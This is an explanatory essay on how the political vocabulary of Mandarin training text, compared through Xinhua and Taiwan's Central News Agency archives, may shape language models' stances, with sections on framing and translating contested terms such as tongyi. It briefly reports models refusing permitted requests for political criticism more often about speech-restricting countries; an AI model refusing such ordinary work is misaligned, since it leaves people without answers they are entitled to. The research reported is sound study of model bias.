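# How the political vocabulary of a training corpus becomes a model's values

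## How a model learns from text, and what counts as a value

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies build these models from enormous collections of existing writing, and people now ask them political questions in dozens of languages. The answer can depend on the language. When researchers at several American universities asked OpenAI's ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China generally does not count as one. When they asked in Chinese, it answered that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'" Tang (2026) reported both replies for the Associated Press in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

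Neither reply is plainly false. Someone who defines democracy by competitive national elections will prefer the English one. An answer that leaves the definition open is more useful to the government of the People's Republic of China (PRC), which describes its system as a "whole-process people's democracy". It is not obvious why the answer should depend on the language of the question.

One explanation for a model's values is its training text. A model learns Chinese largely from text in Chinese, and people in the PRC wrote most of that text under the country's press and internet rules. According to this explanation, a community's political wording fills the corpus, or training text, and the model learns associations among those words. The associations tilt its answers to particular questions toward certain positions, called stances. A stance that recurs across different wordings and tasks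 is a value, a term that here implies nothing about inner experience. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. For example, a corpus may be full of a phrase that hardly affects the model's answers, and a firm stance on one question may not extend beyond it.

### From web page to answer

Before a model can use text, software cuts it into tokens: short strings from a fixed list, such as a common English word, a piece of a rarer one, or a Chinese character. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, then repeats one exercise over trillions of tokens. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity to be reduced, the loss, is

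loss = −Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

with the sum running over every position in the corpus. The lowest loss goes to a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose a hundred sentences in a corpus begin "In 2014 Crimea", and eighty continue "rejoined Russia" while twenty continue "was annexed by Russia". If nothing earlier in the text tells the two groups apart, the loss on these sentences is −80 log p − 20 log(1 − p), where p is the probability of "rejoined", and it is lowest at p = 0.8. Nothing in the formula asks which wording is accurate or fair.

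Usually something earlier in the text does tell them apart. If most of the eighty come from one country's news agencies, the model can learn that too, and the preceding text then determines which continuation is more likely. Language is an especially strong cue, since almost every token indicates which language the text is in. A single model could therefore come to favour different words, and perhaps different positions, in different languages.

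Pretraining teaches a model meaning as well as phrasing. The linguist J. R. Firth argued in the 1950s that a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. A reader who has never seen the word "hryvnia" but reads that a loaf cost forty hryvnias, and that the hryvnia fell against the dollar, will work out that it is a currency. A model does something similar with statistics, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar internal representations. If "separatist" and "motherland", or "president" and "election", often appear near a territory's name, they become part of what the model learns about that territory, even if no sentence in the corpus states an opinion.

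Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a public archive, held more than 250 billion web pages collected over 17 years by February 2024. Developers filter it, remove duplicates and sort it by language. CulturaX, an open dataset built this way from Common Crawl, has 6.3 trillion tokens in all, and nearly 190 million of its documents are in Chinese. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a good deal of news scripted by the Chinese state among those documents. A crawler collects only what is free to read and still online, so it misses paywalled newspapers and posts that censors have deleted. The result is a poor sample of what people think. English-language text has its own slants, such as calling some governments "regimes" and others "administrations".

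After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. To teach it to do so, developers post-train it by showing it example answers, then adjusting it based on which replies people or other models judge to be better. At this stage, they can also train it to decline certain requests, present both sides of a dispute, or follow an official line. A chatbot's answer about China therefore reflects both the corpus and the developer's post-training, and readers can't tell from the answer alone how much each contributed.

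### Names, claims and evaluations

Political vocabulary means the names, set phrases and evaluative words that a community uses for political institutions, events, territories and groups. Much of it is uncontroversial, but a term becomes a contested framing when using it favors one side of an ongoing dispute.

In a 1993 article, the communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as selection and salience. A writer picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them prominent, which promotes a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. The single word "rejoined" emphasises Crimea's earlier history within Russia and implies that there is nothing to put right. "Annexed" emphasises the taking of territory from another state and suggests a wrong. Russia's government favours "rejoined", while Ukraine's government speaks of annexation and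 occupation.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the name "essentially contested concepts" to ideas such as democracy. People agree that these ideas are valuable but keep disagreeing, with reasons on each side, about what counts as a proper example. A dictionary cannot settle such a dispute. On Gallie's account, ChatGPT's Chinese reply made a fair point about the word, which the English reply oddly left out. Still, some related questions are matters of fact, such as whether a country holds multi-party elections for its national leadership.

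A corpus can supply a name, a factual claim or an evaluation, and a model may absorb one without the others. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, which included examples of all three. One issue was whether "the Persian Gulf" is the correct name for the water between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula. Only Mistral-7B rejected the name, but accepting it is little evidence that a model agrees with Tehran on anything else. Another issue was a factual claim about causes, that demands for democracy set off the Arab Spring, and the models split five to four. A third required an evaluation of whether four Arab states were justified in blockading Qatar in 2017, and all nine models opposed the blockade.

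Many set phrases name something, imply a claim about it and evaluate it all at once. "Reunification", the PRC's term for bringing Taiwan under its government, names a possible future event, implies that the two sides were once one country and presents joining them as putting right a division. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) fails any answer that contains "reunification of the motherland" or "province of China". Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature and scores answers by whether they acknowledge the sovereignty of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name; Beijing regards the same phrases as correct descriptions. Such a test detects vocabulary better than evaluation, because a reply that only reported Beijing's claim in Beijing's words would fail along with one that endorsed it.

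*Red AI?* (2023) put 533 questions about the United States and China to GPT-3.5 models in English and Chinese, then compared the content of the answers separately from their sentiment. The separation matters because two answers can state the same facts but differ in tone.

### Script and variety

"In Chinese" is an imprecise description because it doesn't specify the language variety or the writing system. Mainland Mandarin (Putonghua) and Taiwan Mandarin (Guoyu) are varieties, each with its own vocabulary, usage and norms. Simplified and Traditional characters are writing systems. Writers in the PRC mostly use Simplified and those in Taiwan mostly use Traditional, so the script is a clue to the variety but doesn't define it.

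Traditional characters are not a reliable sign that a text comes from Taiwan. People in Hong Kong also write in them, and software can convert one script into the other without changing the words. For example, it turns 视频, the usual mainland word for a video, into 視頻, though people in Taiwan normally write 影片. A developer who gathers Traditional-character pages to represent Taiwan may therefore also collect Hong Kong newspapers and converted mainland articles. To a model, the two scripts partly overlap, because some characters are identical in both (人, "person") and others are different symbols (国 and 國, "country").

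Tests have the same problem. Ko wrote every Chinese prompt in Traditional characters, while *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) used Simplified ones, so the two studies' results for "Chinese" describe slightly different things. Ko suspects that Simplified prompts would draw answers closer to Beijing's position, but did not test this.

### Output, stance and value

An output is a single reply to a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of anything beyond that reply. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, a model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten in response to a neutral request, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the model's own two sides. About 88% of the variation was among passages from the same combination of model, language and topic.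 That share stayed the same when the researchers set the sampling randomness to zero, so the variation came from differences between the prompts. The prompts varied in genre and in the aspect of the topic as well as in phrasing, so 88% overstates the effect of wording alone. Even so, the two replies in the ChatGPT example are too few to establish a difference, though they can illustrate one.

To identify a model's stance, a researcher needs to ask the question in several wordings and have a rule for combining the answers. Alali and colleagues asked each question in three versions and took the majority answer. All nine models gave the same answer every time when asked whether Palestinians are oppressed. But eight of the nine gave the opposite answer to at least one version when asked which side is justified in the dispute over Kashmir, and a two-to-one majority hardly counts as a position.

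Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, used a scale from "only pro" through "neutral" to "only con" instead of a vote between two sides. Refusals have their own category, so they aren't counted as neutral. The scale also shows shifts from hostile to lukewarm, which a vote can miss. They applied it to writing tasks such as a letter to one's boss, the plot of a novel and the outline of a report, each on one of 60 political issues.

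That variety of tasks comes closer to testing whether a model holds a value. If a model favours a government when asked about it directly, it should also favour that government when drafting a speech, summarising a news story or comparing two constitutions, and it should continue to do so under some pressure. Alali and colleagues applied pressure by supplying arguments for the other side, supplying arguments for both sides, reversing the question and changing its language. In 118 of the 216 pairings of a model with an issue, the model kept its stance throughout. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five of the 24 issues and Mistral-7B on 19. Changing the language affected stances more than any other method.

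If a model's political lean reverses when the language of the prompt changes, the lean is at most a value the model shows in a particular language, not a value of the model as a whole. Even this holds only if the model's answers differ more between languages than they ordinarily do between rewordings of the same question in one language.

### Rival explanations for a language difference

Even if a gap passes this test, the corpus may not have produced it, since several other causes could explain it. A gap also does not always appear. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* compared English prompts with Russian, French and Simplified Chinese versions and found only marginal differences.

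Post-training is the hardest cause to rule out from outside a company. Lim and Röttger compared models from American and Chinese developers and measured the distance between their distributions of stances, where zero means identical. Switching the prompt language moved the distribution by 0.066 on average, and switching the developer's country moved it by 0.056. A model's origin therefore matters nearly as much as the prompt language. But origin includes the developer's deliberate choices as well as its choice of training text. Training text and post-training can also combine. If a developer's example answers are mostly in English, they may reshape the model's English replies and leave its Chinese replies closer to the corpus.

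Refusal rules are a special case of post-training. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for political criticism of various governments. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that on average the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict such speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. The board asked only in English, so its result compares countries rather than languages. A model that refused more often in one language could also produce a gap between languages, but where researchers have checked, refusals explain little of that gap. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found state-aligned framing in 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6%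 of answers to English ones, while refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese. *Model Audit*, a 2026 rerun, on newer models, of the comparison by Waight and colleagues, left out every question that a model had refused in either language, and answers about China's leaders and institutions were still more favourable in Chinese.

A model may also be worse at one of the languages, and might miss a negation or agree too readily with whatever the question suggests. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) dealt with the second problem by asking questions in opposed framings, so that a habit of saying yes would cancel out. All 11 models still leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English. A general change of tone is harder to rule out. In Lim and Röttger's data, the share of wholly positive answers from Meta's Llama-3.3 rose from 7.0% in English to 16.7% in Chinese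 on issues concerning China, but it also rose from 10.7% to 15.8% on issues concerning the United States. So perhaps half of the shift is not specific to China. That estimate is rough, because the American list includes topics such as China's panda diplomacy, on which a positive answer favours China.

Translating a prompt can change the question. Alali and colleagues used automatic translation, and in one of their printed examples the English question is which side "is justified" in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The Ukrainian version keeps that sense, but the Russian version uses *vystupila*, so the question becomes roughly which side "came forward" in the conflict, with no mention of justification. Different answers to the Ukrainian and Russian prompts would therefore prove nothing about the model's politics. Amayuelas and colleagues reduced this risk by translating only short fixed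 phrases, which they could check one by one. They accept, however, that with a single translation they cannot fully separate the effect of the language from the effect of their wording.

When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it retrieves can change its answers, even if the model learned no political lean in training. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots cited the Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times when replying in Mandarin but never cited Sputnik when replying in English.

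Finally, people who write in different languages may really disagree, and a model that reflects the disagreement has learned its corpus correctly. Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether the pattern they found across languages followed known differences in cultural values and found no match beyond chance, but they asked about topics such as gender and renewable energy, not China's government. Cultural differences would also reach the model through the corpus, so they challenge only the narrower idea that official wording, rather than the ordinary opinions of a language's speakers, tilts the answers. Separating the influence of official wording from that of ordinary opinion requires examining the text before any model has learned from it.

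## Xinhua and Taiwan's Central News Agency: two corpora of Mandarin

Mandarin is a good language for examining that text because two rival governments have promoted separate standards of it since 1949. That year the Communists won the Chinese civil war and founded the PRC, and the government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan. The government in Taiwan kept Guoyu ("national language") as its standard and imposed it in schools for decades. In the 1950s the PRC renamed its own standard Putonghua ("common speech") and simplified many characters. Few people or newspapers crossed the Taiwan Strait until the late 1980s, so each side coined its own names for new institutions and products. *Taiwanese Mandarin* describes how colloquial Mandarin in Taiwan also borrowed words from Hokkien, a local Chinese language, and to a lesser extent from Japanese.

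Linguists often compare the two varieties using Chinese Gigaword, a collection of news-agency stories that the Linguistic Data Consortium published in 2003. The stories come from Xinhua, the PRC's state news agency, and Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA). According to Sketch Engine's *Chinese Gigaword*, the Xinhua part has more than 200 million words and the CNA part more than 380 million, all from 1990 to 2002. *Detecting and Analyzing the Development of Quadri-syllabic Idiomatic Constructions*, a study of four-character idioms, counts 734,741 Xinhua stories and 1,602,174 CNA stories. A later edition continues to 2004 and adds a much smaller sample of Singapore's *Lianhe Zaobao* newspaper.

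The two agencies' archives are comparable corpora because journalists on each side wrote the same kind of text in the same years without translating each other's work. Lian and Hsieh (2024) explain in *A Topic-aware Comparable Corpus of Chinese Variations* that such corpora avoid the distortion found in parallel corpora, where the wording of the original text influences its translation. But no two stories in comparable corpora have quite the same content, so a difference in words may only reflect a difference in subject.

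### Frequency

CNA's archive is almost twice the size of Xinhua's, so raw counts mislead. Linguists therefore convert them to a rate:

normalised frequency = (occurrences ÷ corpus size) × 1,000,000

Huang and Huang (2022), in *Cross-strait Variations on Two Near-synonymous Loanwords xie2shang1 and tan2pan4*, published counts of *xieshang* (协商), roughly "consult", and *tanpan* (谈判), "negotiate". Both words entered modern Chinese in the later nineteenth century, partly through Japanese. A Taiwanese dictionary defines *xieshang* as discussion among parties who disagree, aimed at reaching a conclusion they can all accept. Huang and Huang take *tanpan* to suggest two parties, each seeking the best outcome for itself. A journalist's choice between the two words may therefore make talks sound friendlier or more adversarial.

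| | CNA | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus size (tokens) | 735,499,000 | 382,881,000 |
| *Xieshang*, occurrences | 91,998 | 20,215 |
| *Xieshang*, per million | 125 | 53 |
| *Tanpan*, occurrences | 111,619 | 67,301 |
| *Tanpan*, per million | 152 | 176 |

For *xieshang* in CNA, the sum is 91,998 ÷ 735,499,000 × 1,000,000, or about 125 per million. CNA's rate is 2.4 times Xinhua's. *Tanpan* shows what the conversion is for: CNA printed it far more often in total, but Xinhua used it at a rate about 16% higher. (The token counts are roughly double Sketch Engine's word counts, probably because they count characters. Using words instead would double the rates but barely change the ratios.)

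Huang and Huang then tested whether chance could explain the gaps. Their statistic, log-likelihood, compares each observed count O with the count E that would be expected if both agencies used the word at the same rate:

log-likelihood = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

If both agencies used *xieshang* at the same rate, about 73,800 of its 112,213 occurrences would be in CNA's archive. The archive has 91,998, which gives a test statistic of 14,604. The statistic for *tanpan* is 895. Values above 10.8 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so both results are statistically significant, but with a billion tokens almost any difference would be. The test also assumes that occurrences are independent, which is untrue of news because one summit can put the word "negotiate" into dozens of stories. The size of the gap is more informative. *Xieshang* made up 45% of CNA's uses of the two words and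 23% of Xinhua's.

Huang and Huang's totals for the whole collection exceed the two agencies' combined counts by 436 for *xieshang* and 1,630 for *tanpan*. If those extra cases come from *Zaobao*, the Singaporean paper used *xieshang* rather than *tanpan* 21% of the time, close to Xinhua's share. This evidence is thin, but good corpus data on political words in Singapore is scarce. *An Analysis of the Differences Among Regional Varieties of Chinese* (2022) reviews research on Singapore, Indonesia and Macau, most of which concerns general vocabulary and grammar.

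### Collocation and word sketches

Frequency shows how often a word occurs, while collocation, the tendency of words to keep company, gives some idea of how people use it. A common measure is mutual information:

mutual information = log₂(observed co-occurrences ÷ co-occurrences expected by chance)

A pair that occurs together eight times as often as chance would predict scores 3. The measure exaggerates rare pairings. In CNA's stories, *kaishi* ("begin") appears with *tanpan* 245 times and scores 11.24, while a word meaning "up to" appears with *tanpan* 12 times and scores 14.15. A search limited to neighbouring words also misses collocates further away, a problem raised in *Collocation analysis of news discourse and its ideological implications*, a study of the ethnic label "Hakka" in Taiwanese news.

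A word sketch groups a word's collocates by grammatical role, so that a verb's subjects appear in one list and its objects in another. Software does the sorting and makes many mistakes. In *Comparison of Zhòngshì 'Emphasize' in the Chinese Mainland and Taiwan*, Shan Wang (2023) checked the 999 objects that the software listed for this verb in each archive and found that only 427 were correct for Xinhua, compared with 750 for CNA. A researcher who skipped this check could mistake the software's uneven accuracy for a difference between the two varieties of Mandarin.

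In Huang and Huang's word sketches, *xieshang* and *tanpan* appear with many of the same words in Xinhua, such as "political parties" and "leaders". In CNA they share little beyond neutral words like "both sides". There, *xieshang* goes with "three parties", "general budget bill" and "amendment", while *tanpan* goes with trade and air traffic rights. Huang and Huang conclude that people in Taiwan distinguish the two words, reserving *xieshang* almost entirely for politics, while people on the mainland mix them. They suggest, but do not test, that rounds of language-education reform on the mainland may be the reason.

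Institutions seem to me a likelier explanation.

In Taiwan's legislature, *xieshang* is the formal bargaining in which competing party caucuses settle bills and budgets. On the mainland, the word is part of the name of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body led by the Communist Party. That name probably explains why "people" heads the list of subjects for *xieshang* in both archives and why "committee member" heads Xinhua's list of objects.

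The collocates of *tanpan* mostly come from the news of the period. They include Long Yongtu, who negotiated China's entry to the World Trade Organization, and Saeb Erekat, the Palestinian negotiator, whom Huang and Huang mistake for a Pakistani diplomat. Erekat's name appears 33 times per 10,000 uses of *tanpan* in Xinhua and 12 times in CNA, which reflects how much each agency covered the Middle East.

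Huang and Huang also compared the kind of event each verb describes and found almost no difference. In both corpora, the verbs describe a process with a beginning and no definite end. The one exception is that "begin" accompanies *xieshang* more often in CNA, 42 times per 10,000 uses against 8 in Xinhua. This exception needs checking, because the raw count and both scores behind CNA's figure are identical to those printed for *tanpan* in Xinhua, which looks like a copying error.

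### Three kinds of difference

The simplest difference is that the two agencies use different words for the same thing. Hong and Huang (2013), in *Cross-Strait Lexical Differences*, report that CNA used *jichengche* for "taxi" 22,670 times and Xinhua 68 times, while Xinhua used *chuzuche* 5,935 times and CNA 422 times. To find out how common such pairs are, they compared two Chinese versions of WordNet, an English database that groups words by concept. One version was made at Peking University and the other at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. The two versions shared no translation for 28,898 of 99,642 concepts, or 29%.

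That figure overstates the divide. Verbs differed most, at 76%, but in 71% of those cases the two translations shared a character, as with *liji* and *like*, which both mean "immediately" and are ordinary words on both sides. Hong and Huang then took the nouns and verbs with entirely different translations and kept the pairs in which each word was more common in its own side's news. This left 302 noun pairs and 461 verb pairs. Some of these still exaggerate the difference. For example, the mainland dictionary gives *shuangxiuri* ("two days off") for "weekend", but Xinhua used the supposedly Taiwanese *zhoumo* more than four times as often.

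Most such pairs have no political content, but a few do. For "lay off", the Taiwanese version of WordNet gives *jiegu*, "dismiss", while the mainland version gives *xiagang*, "leave one's post", which does not refer to the employer. *Xiagang* became common in the 1990s, when state enterprises laid off millions of workers.

The two sides can also use the same word in different senses or with different connotations, which is harder to detect. Hong and Huang compared 6,637 words that both dictionaries gave for the same concept, and found 757 whose frequencies in the two archives differed by more than the average gap. They describe these words as having differences within their sameness, but a difference in frequency alone does not establish a difference in meaning.

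Wang and Huang (2018), in *From near synonyms to power relation variations in communication*, compared the meanings of *guli* and *mianli*, two verbs for "encourage", and asked what each implies about the relative standing of the person encouraging and the person encouraged. In English, similarly, a general may exhort the troops, but a private who exhorted the general would sound presumptuous. Wang and Huang found that the same pair of verbs expresses different power relations in Taiwan and on the mainland, so a reader from the other side can misjudge who ranks above whom. They call this a difference in stance and propose using comparable corpora to detect stance automatically. They use the word more broadly than this report does, since a verb can imply a hierarchy without the writer approving of it.

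Political disputes can also be about whom a shared word covers. In October 2025 Xinhua published three commentaries calling for "patriots governing Taiwan" after unification. According to Lingua Sinica's *Bullying Bylines*, Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council replied that Beijing uses "patriots" to mean people loyal to the Communist Party.

Finally, some rival names express a political claim. The PRC calls the Communist victory of 1949 *jiefang* ("liberation"), whereas the government in Taipei long spoke of the mainland's *lunxian*, its "fall" into enemy hands. Beijing calls its goal for Taiwan *tongyi* ("unification" or "reunification"), and many opponents in Taiwan call the same prospect *bingtun* ("annexation"). Linguists also have to choose between political terms in their own writing. Shan Wang, at the University of Macau, writes of "China's Taiwan region". Karen Huang (2024), in *Words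 of Influence*, writes of Taiwan and China as separate places. Hong and Huang use *liang'an* ("the two shores"), which leaves open whether Taiwan is part of China.

Published corpus comparisons of how the two agencies use overtly political words such as *minzhu* ("democracy"), *jiefang* and *tongyi* are hard to find. Researchers have used Gigaword to compare more ordinary words. *A Comparative Analysis of Vocabulary in Cross-Strait News* (Wang, 2024) examines the verb *tigao* ("improve"), and *A Comparable Corpus-Based Study of Cross-Strait Varieties* examines words for attention. In the Macau essay *結與解*, Wang Zhenwei argues that preconceived value judgements distort how each side understands political terms. The essay discusses *minzhu* at length but does not count its uses. The claim that the two varieties encode different politics therefore rests mostly on studies of words that are not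 especially political.

### Mainland terms in Taiwan

The varieties have also borrowed from each other. According to Li's Japanese lecture *中国語教育における「華語」の受容*, words from Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore became fashionable among young mainlanders after the PRC's economic reforms began in the late 1970s, and many are now standard. More recently, entertainment and social media have carried words the other way. In Karen Huang's analysis of the first 57,228 responses to an online quiz about mainland terms in Taiwan, 79% of the Taiwanese participants admitted using such terms and 95% had noticed others doing so. The quiz grew out of a viral video on the subject and attracted mostly millennials, so these percentages don't describe Taiwan as a whole.

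Participants objected most to words that displace a Taiwanese equivalent. For example, *zhiliang* means "quality" on the mainland but physical "mass" in Taiwan, where the word for "quality" is *pinzhi*. They minded *zouxin* ("take to heart") less, because Taiwan Mandarin has no direct equivalent. People who correct others' usage online are nicknamed *zhiyu jingcha*, roughly "China-language police", which includes a derogatory old name for China. Even they disagree about which words to correct. *Guji* means "estimate" in both Taiwan and the mainland, but people dispute whether using it for "probably" is a mainland habit.

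The critics regard the borrowed words as part of Beijing's effort to absorb Taiwan, and worry that children who grow up with mainland videos will feel closer to China. Their opponents reply that languages always borrow, as Taiwan Mandarin did when it took *biandang* ("boxed lunch") from Japanese, and that a free society should not police speech. Karen Huang found that these opponents did not favour the PRC either. They treated Taiwan as an independent nation and saw tolerance of foreign words as one way it differed from China. A Taiwanese speaker's use of *zhiliang* therefore reveals very little about their politics.

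Borrowing also makes it harder to sort text by origin. Hong and Huang searched the web for the name of Barack Obama, which is *Oubama* in Taiwan and *Aobama* on the mainland. Among pages in Traditional characters, the mainland spelling had 10.1 million results and the Taiwanese one had 4.67 million. Hong Kong's press also writes *Aobama*, which probably accounts for many of those pages. Usage varies within the mainland too. A reader of Language Log's *Taiwan Mandarin vs. Mainland Mandarin* pointed out that the supposedly Taiwanese word for "tomato" is also the usual one in Shanghai.

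### From usage to values

*Zhiliang* and *pinzhi* both mean "quality", but Xinhua mostly uses the first and CNA the second. Shan Wang compares the objects of the verb *zhongshi*, "to attach importance to", to infer what each side cares about. In Xinhua, *zhiliang* is the object 337 times and *pinzhi* 7 times. In CNA the figures are 16 and 307. Wang concludes that the mainland attaches importance to quality across its industries and that Taiwan cares about the quality of construction. But the two words together total 344 in Xinhua and 323 in CNA. Xinhua's rate is still higher, since its archive is smaller, but most of the contrast comes from the regional difference in vocabulary.

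Some of the objects that occur only in Xinhua are even less informative about the mainland. Wang illustrates "information technology" with a sentence about Mexico's priorities, "immigrants" with one about the United States, and "guns" with one about North Korea. Xinhua reports foreign news, and this method counts its statements about what other countries value as evidence of what China values. *Minzhu* and "human rights" appear as objects of the verb in both archives, but this doesn't show whether the two sides mean the same thing by them.

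Genre explains some of the remaining differences. Among the abstract subjects that appear with *zhongshi* only in Xinhua, 75% are political bodies such as ministries, compared with 45% for CNA. Wang infers that political bodies played an important role on the mainland. They surely did, but a state agency that relays official announcements would produce the same figure even if the public took little notice of those bodies.

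One remedy is to collect what ordinary people write. Lian and Hsieh gathered posts from Dcard, a Taiwanese forum aimed at university students, and Weibo, a mainland microblogging site. The two groups of users were hard to compare. Men wrote 74% of the Dcard posts about working out but only 37% of those on Weibo, where posts were less than half as long. The software also split *shipin* ("video") into its two characters, which then appeared among Weibo's most frequent words as "to look at" and "repeatedly". Lian and Hsieh had to collect the Weibo posts by hand because of the site's restrictions, and they call their data insufficient for reliable conclusions. Their test topics were exercise and weight loss, so the corpus has not yet provided evidence about political vocabulary.

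The dates of the text also matter. Gigaword ends before most of the current disputes over Taiwan, and its contents changed over the years it covers. The Kuomintang, then Taiwan's ruling party, owned CNA until 1996, when a new law made it a publicly funded national agency. The party lost the presidency in 2000. Averages over the whole period conceal any effect of these changes, but dividing the text by year can produce apparent changes in meaning that may come from the sample. *Achieving Semantic Consistency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examined twenty years of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and found that older methods of measuring a word's meaning from its contexts were unstable over short periods when the amount of text was uneven. English political usage also changes. Elkobi's *US-CHINA ZIGZAG* traces how speeches in the US Congress addressed the PRC and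 the Republic of China as American policy shifted back and forth.

Editorial policy can produce different word choices even when both sides write in the same language variety. *Divergent news representations of Lien Chan's visit to China* (2009) compares how two English-language newspapers, the mainland's *China Daily* and Taiwan's *China Post*, covered a 2005 visit to the mainland by the Kuomintang's chairman. Their word choices diverged, which the study attributes to the newspapers' political functions. Because both write in English, differences between varieties of Mandarin cannot explain the result. Hung and Hsieh (2020), *Exploring Discourse on Same-sex Marriage in Taiwan*, examines how opponents and supporters of same-sex marriage used two Taiwanese words for "homosexual", *tongzhi* and *tongxinglian*. The two groups differ in stance but share a variety, which makes the link between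 wording and politics much easier to see. A similar study of *tongyi* could compare newspapers within Taiwan before comparing Taiwan with the mainland.

A language model in pretraining learns the association between *xieshang* and budget bills whether it comes from Taiwan's values, its legislature's procedures or CNA's choice of stories. Explaining why a corpus has a slant is therefore a separate problem from predicting what a model will learn from it. But claiming that the model has learned a community's values, and not just its news agency's habits, requires evidence about the community.

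In *Comparison of the Democratic Concepts of the People*, Wu and Xiao (2021) found that survey respondents in mainland China and Taiwan expressed similar support for democracy. Taiwanese respondents believed more deeply and more widely in participation and pluralism, while the two populations were closer on equality, freedom, and checks and balances. Respondents may be cautious when answering questions about politics, particularly on the mainland. Still, the surveys distinguish how much people approve of democracy from what they think it requires, which a count of *minzhu* ("democracy") in news stories would not.

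## Translating contested political terms

Comparable corpora deliberately leave out translations, but much political writing reaches its readers through a translator. Translators aim for equivalence, which means giving the new text the same meaning or effect as the original. A word-for-word match is rare, and in 1965 the linguist J. C. Catford called departures from it, such as turning a noun into a verb, "shifts". Some shifts are optional. Others are forced by vocabulary and grammar because, as the linguist Roman Jakobson pointed out in 1959, languages differ mainly in what a speaker has to mention. Anyone who translates "my cousin" into Chinese has to find out the cousin's sex, which side of the family they are on and who is older, because Chinese has eight words for cousins and no general one. When the term is political, the detail the translator has to supply may be what people disagree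 about.

### Unification or reunification

*Tongyi* (统一) means roughly "to make one". Chinese writers use it for both the founding of the German Empire in 1871 and the joining of East and West Germany in 1990. English speakers call the first unification and the second reunification, because Germany had been one country before its division. A translator has to make the same choice when *tongyi* refers to Taiwan, and "reunification" implies that Taiwan and China were once united. Chinese writers can mark the distinction by putting *chongxin* ("again") in front of *tongyi*, but Beijing's standard phrases do not include it. Hsieh (2019), in a guide to cross-strait terms, slightly overstates the difference by writing that the distinction exists only in English.

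Linguists call this kind of built-in assumption a presupposition, and it remains even when the statement is denied. "Taiwan rejects reunification" implies an earlier union just as much as "Taiwan wants reunification."

Whether Taiwan and China were once united depends on what "China" refers to. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *Will Taiwan Reunify with China?* (2025) objects to "reunify" because the Republic of China has never been part of the People's Republic of China, which is true. Its claim that Taiwan and China were never a single entity is harder to defend, because the Qing dynasty ruled at least part of the island from the 1680s until it ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895, and the Republic of China governed both sides of the strait between 1945 and 1949.

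"Unification" avoids the claim in "reunification" that the two sides were once united, but from Beijing's standpoint that omission makes Taiwan look like a separate country about to join another. "Annexation", the opponents' word, implies that Beijing would be taking territory that isn't its own. The Chinese term *tongyi* isn't neutral either, since it presents the outcome as a coming together, but it doesn't specify whether the two sides were united before. None of the three English words does quite the same. "Reunification" has not always marked a writer as sympathetic to Beijing. In 1987, when Taipei still claimed to be the government of all China, Taiwan Review's *The Question Of Reunification* used "reunification" in one paragraph and "peaceful unification" in the next.

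*Tongyi* can also mean "unity", a condition rather than an event. Beijing's first white paper on Taiwan, *The Taiwan Question and “Reunification” of China* (Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office, 1993), opens with every state's right to safeguard *guojia tongyi*, which the English version translates as "national unity". The next paragraph refers to the Chinese people's struggle to safeguard *guojia tongyi*, but the English version drops the verb "safeguard" and has a struggle for "national reunification". A country can safeguard unity only while it has it and can reunify only after losing it, so the English separates two ideas that the Chinese text expresses with the same phrase.

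A common way to check a translation is back-translation: a second translator, who has not seen the original, turns the new text back into the first language, and someone compares the result with the original. Here is what happens to *tongyi*:

| Original | English translation | Back-translation | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *tongyi* | unification | *tongyi* | match |
| *tongyi* | reunification | *tongyi* | match |
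| *tongyi* | annexation | *bingtun* | mismatch |

Back-translation can show that "annexation" is a mistranslation of *tongyi*, because Chinese has a separate word for annexation. It can't separate "unification" from "reunification", since both go back into Chinese as *tongyi*, although only "reunification" implies an earlier union. Starting from English is only a little better. "Reunification" becomes *tongyi*, and a second translator who is used to Beijing's English will probably turn it back into "reunification". The two English texts then match, although the Chinese text didn't mention an earlier union. If the second translator writes "unification" instead, the person comparing the texts may take it for a difference of style.

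A distinction made in English can also disappear in Chinese. In the communiqué that established diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "recognizes" the PRC as China's sole legal government but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. American officials have long maintained that acknowledging a position does not mean endorsing it. The Chinese version, which the white paper quotes, uses *chengren* (承认) for both verbs. The Chinese version of the 1972 communiqué uses the weaker *renshidao*, "is aware", for "acknowledges".

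### How translators reframe a story

Translators take part in political disputes, though they can also mistranslate by accident. In *Translation and Conflict* (2006), Mona Baker argued that translators circulate, and sometimes resist, the narratives that sustain conflicts. A narrative here is a story that people believe about the world and act on, such as the story of a nation that foreigners divided and that has yet to be reunited. In his interview with Baker, *Ethics of Renarration* (2008), Chesterman takes from the book the lesson that what people choose to translate matters as well as how they translate it.

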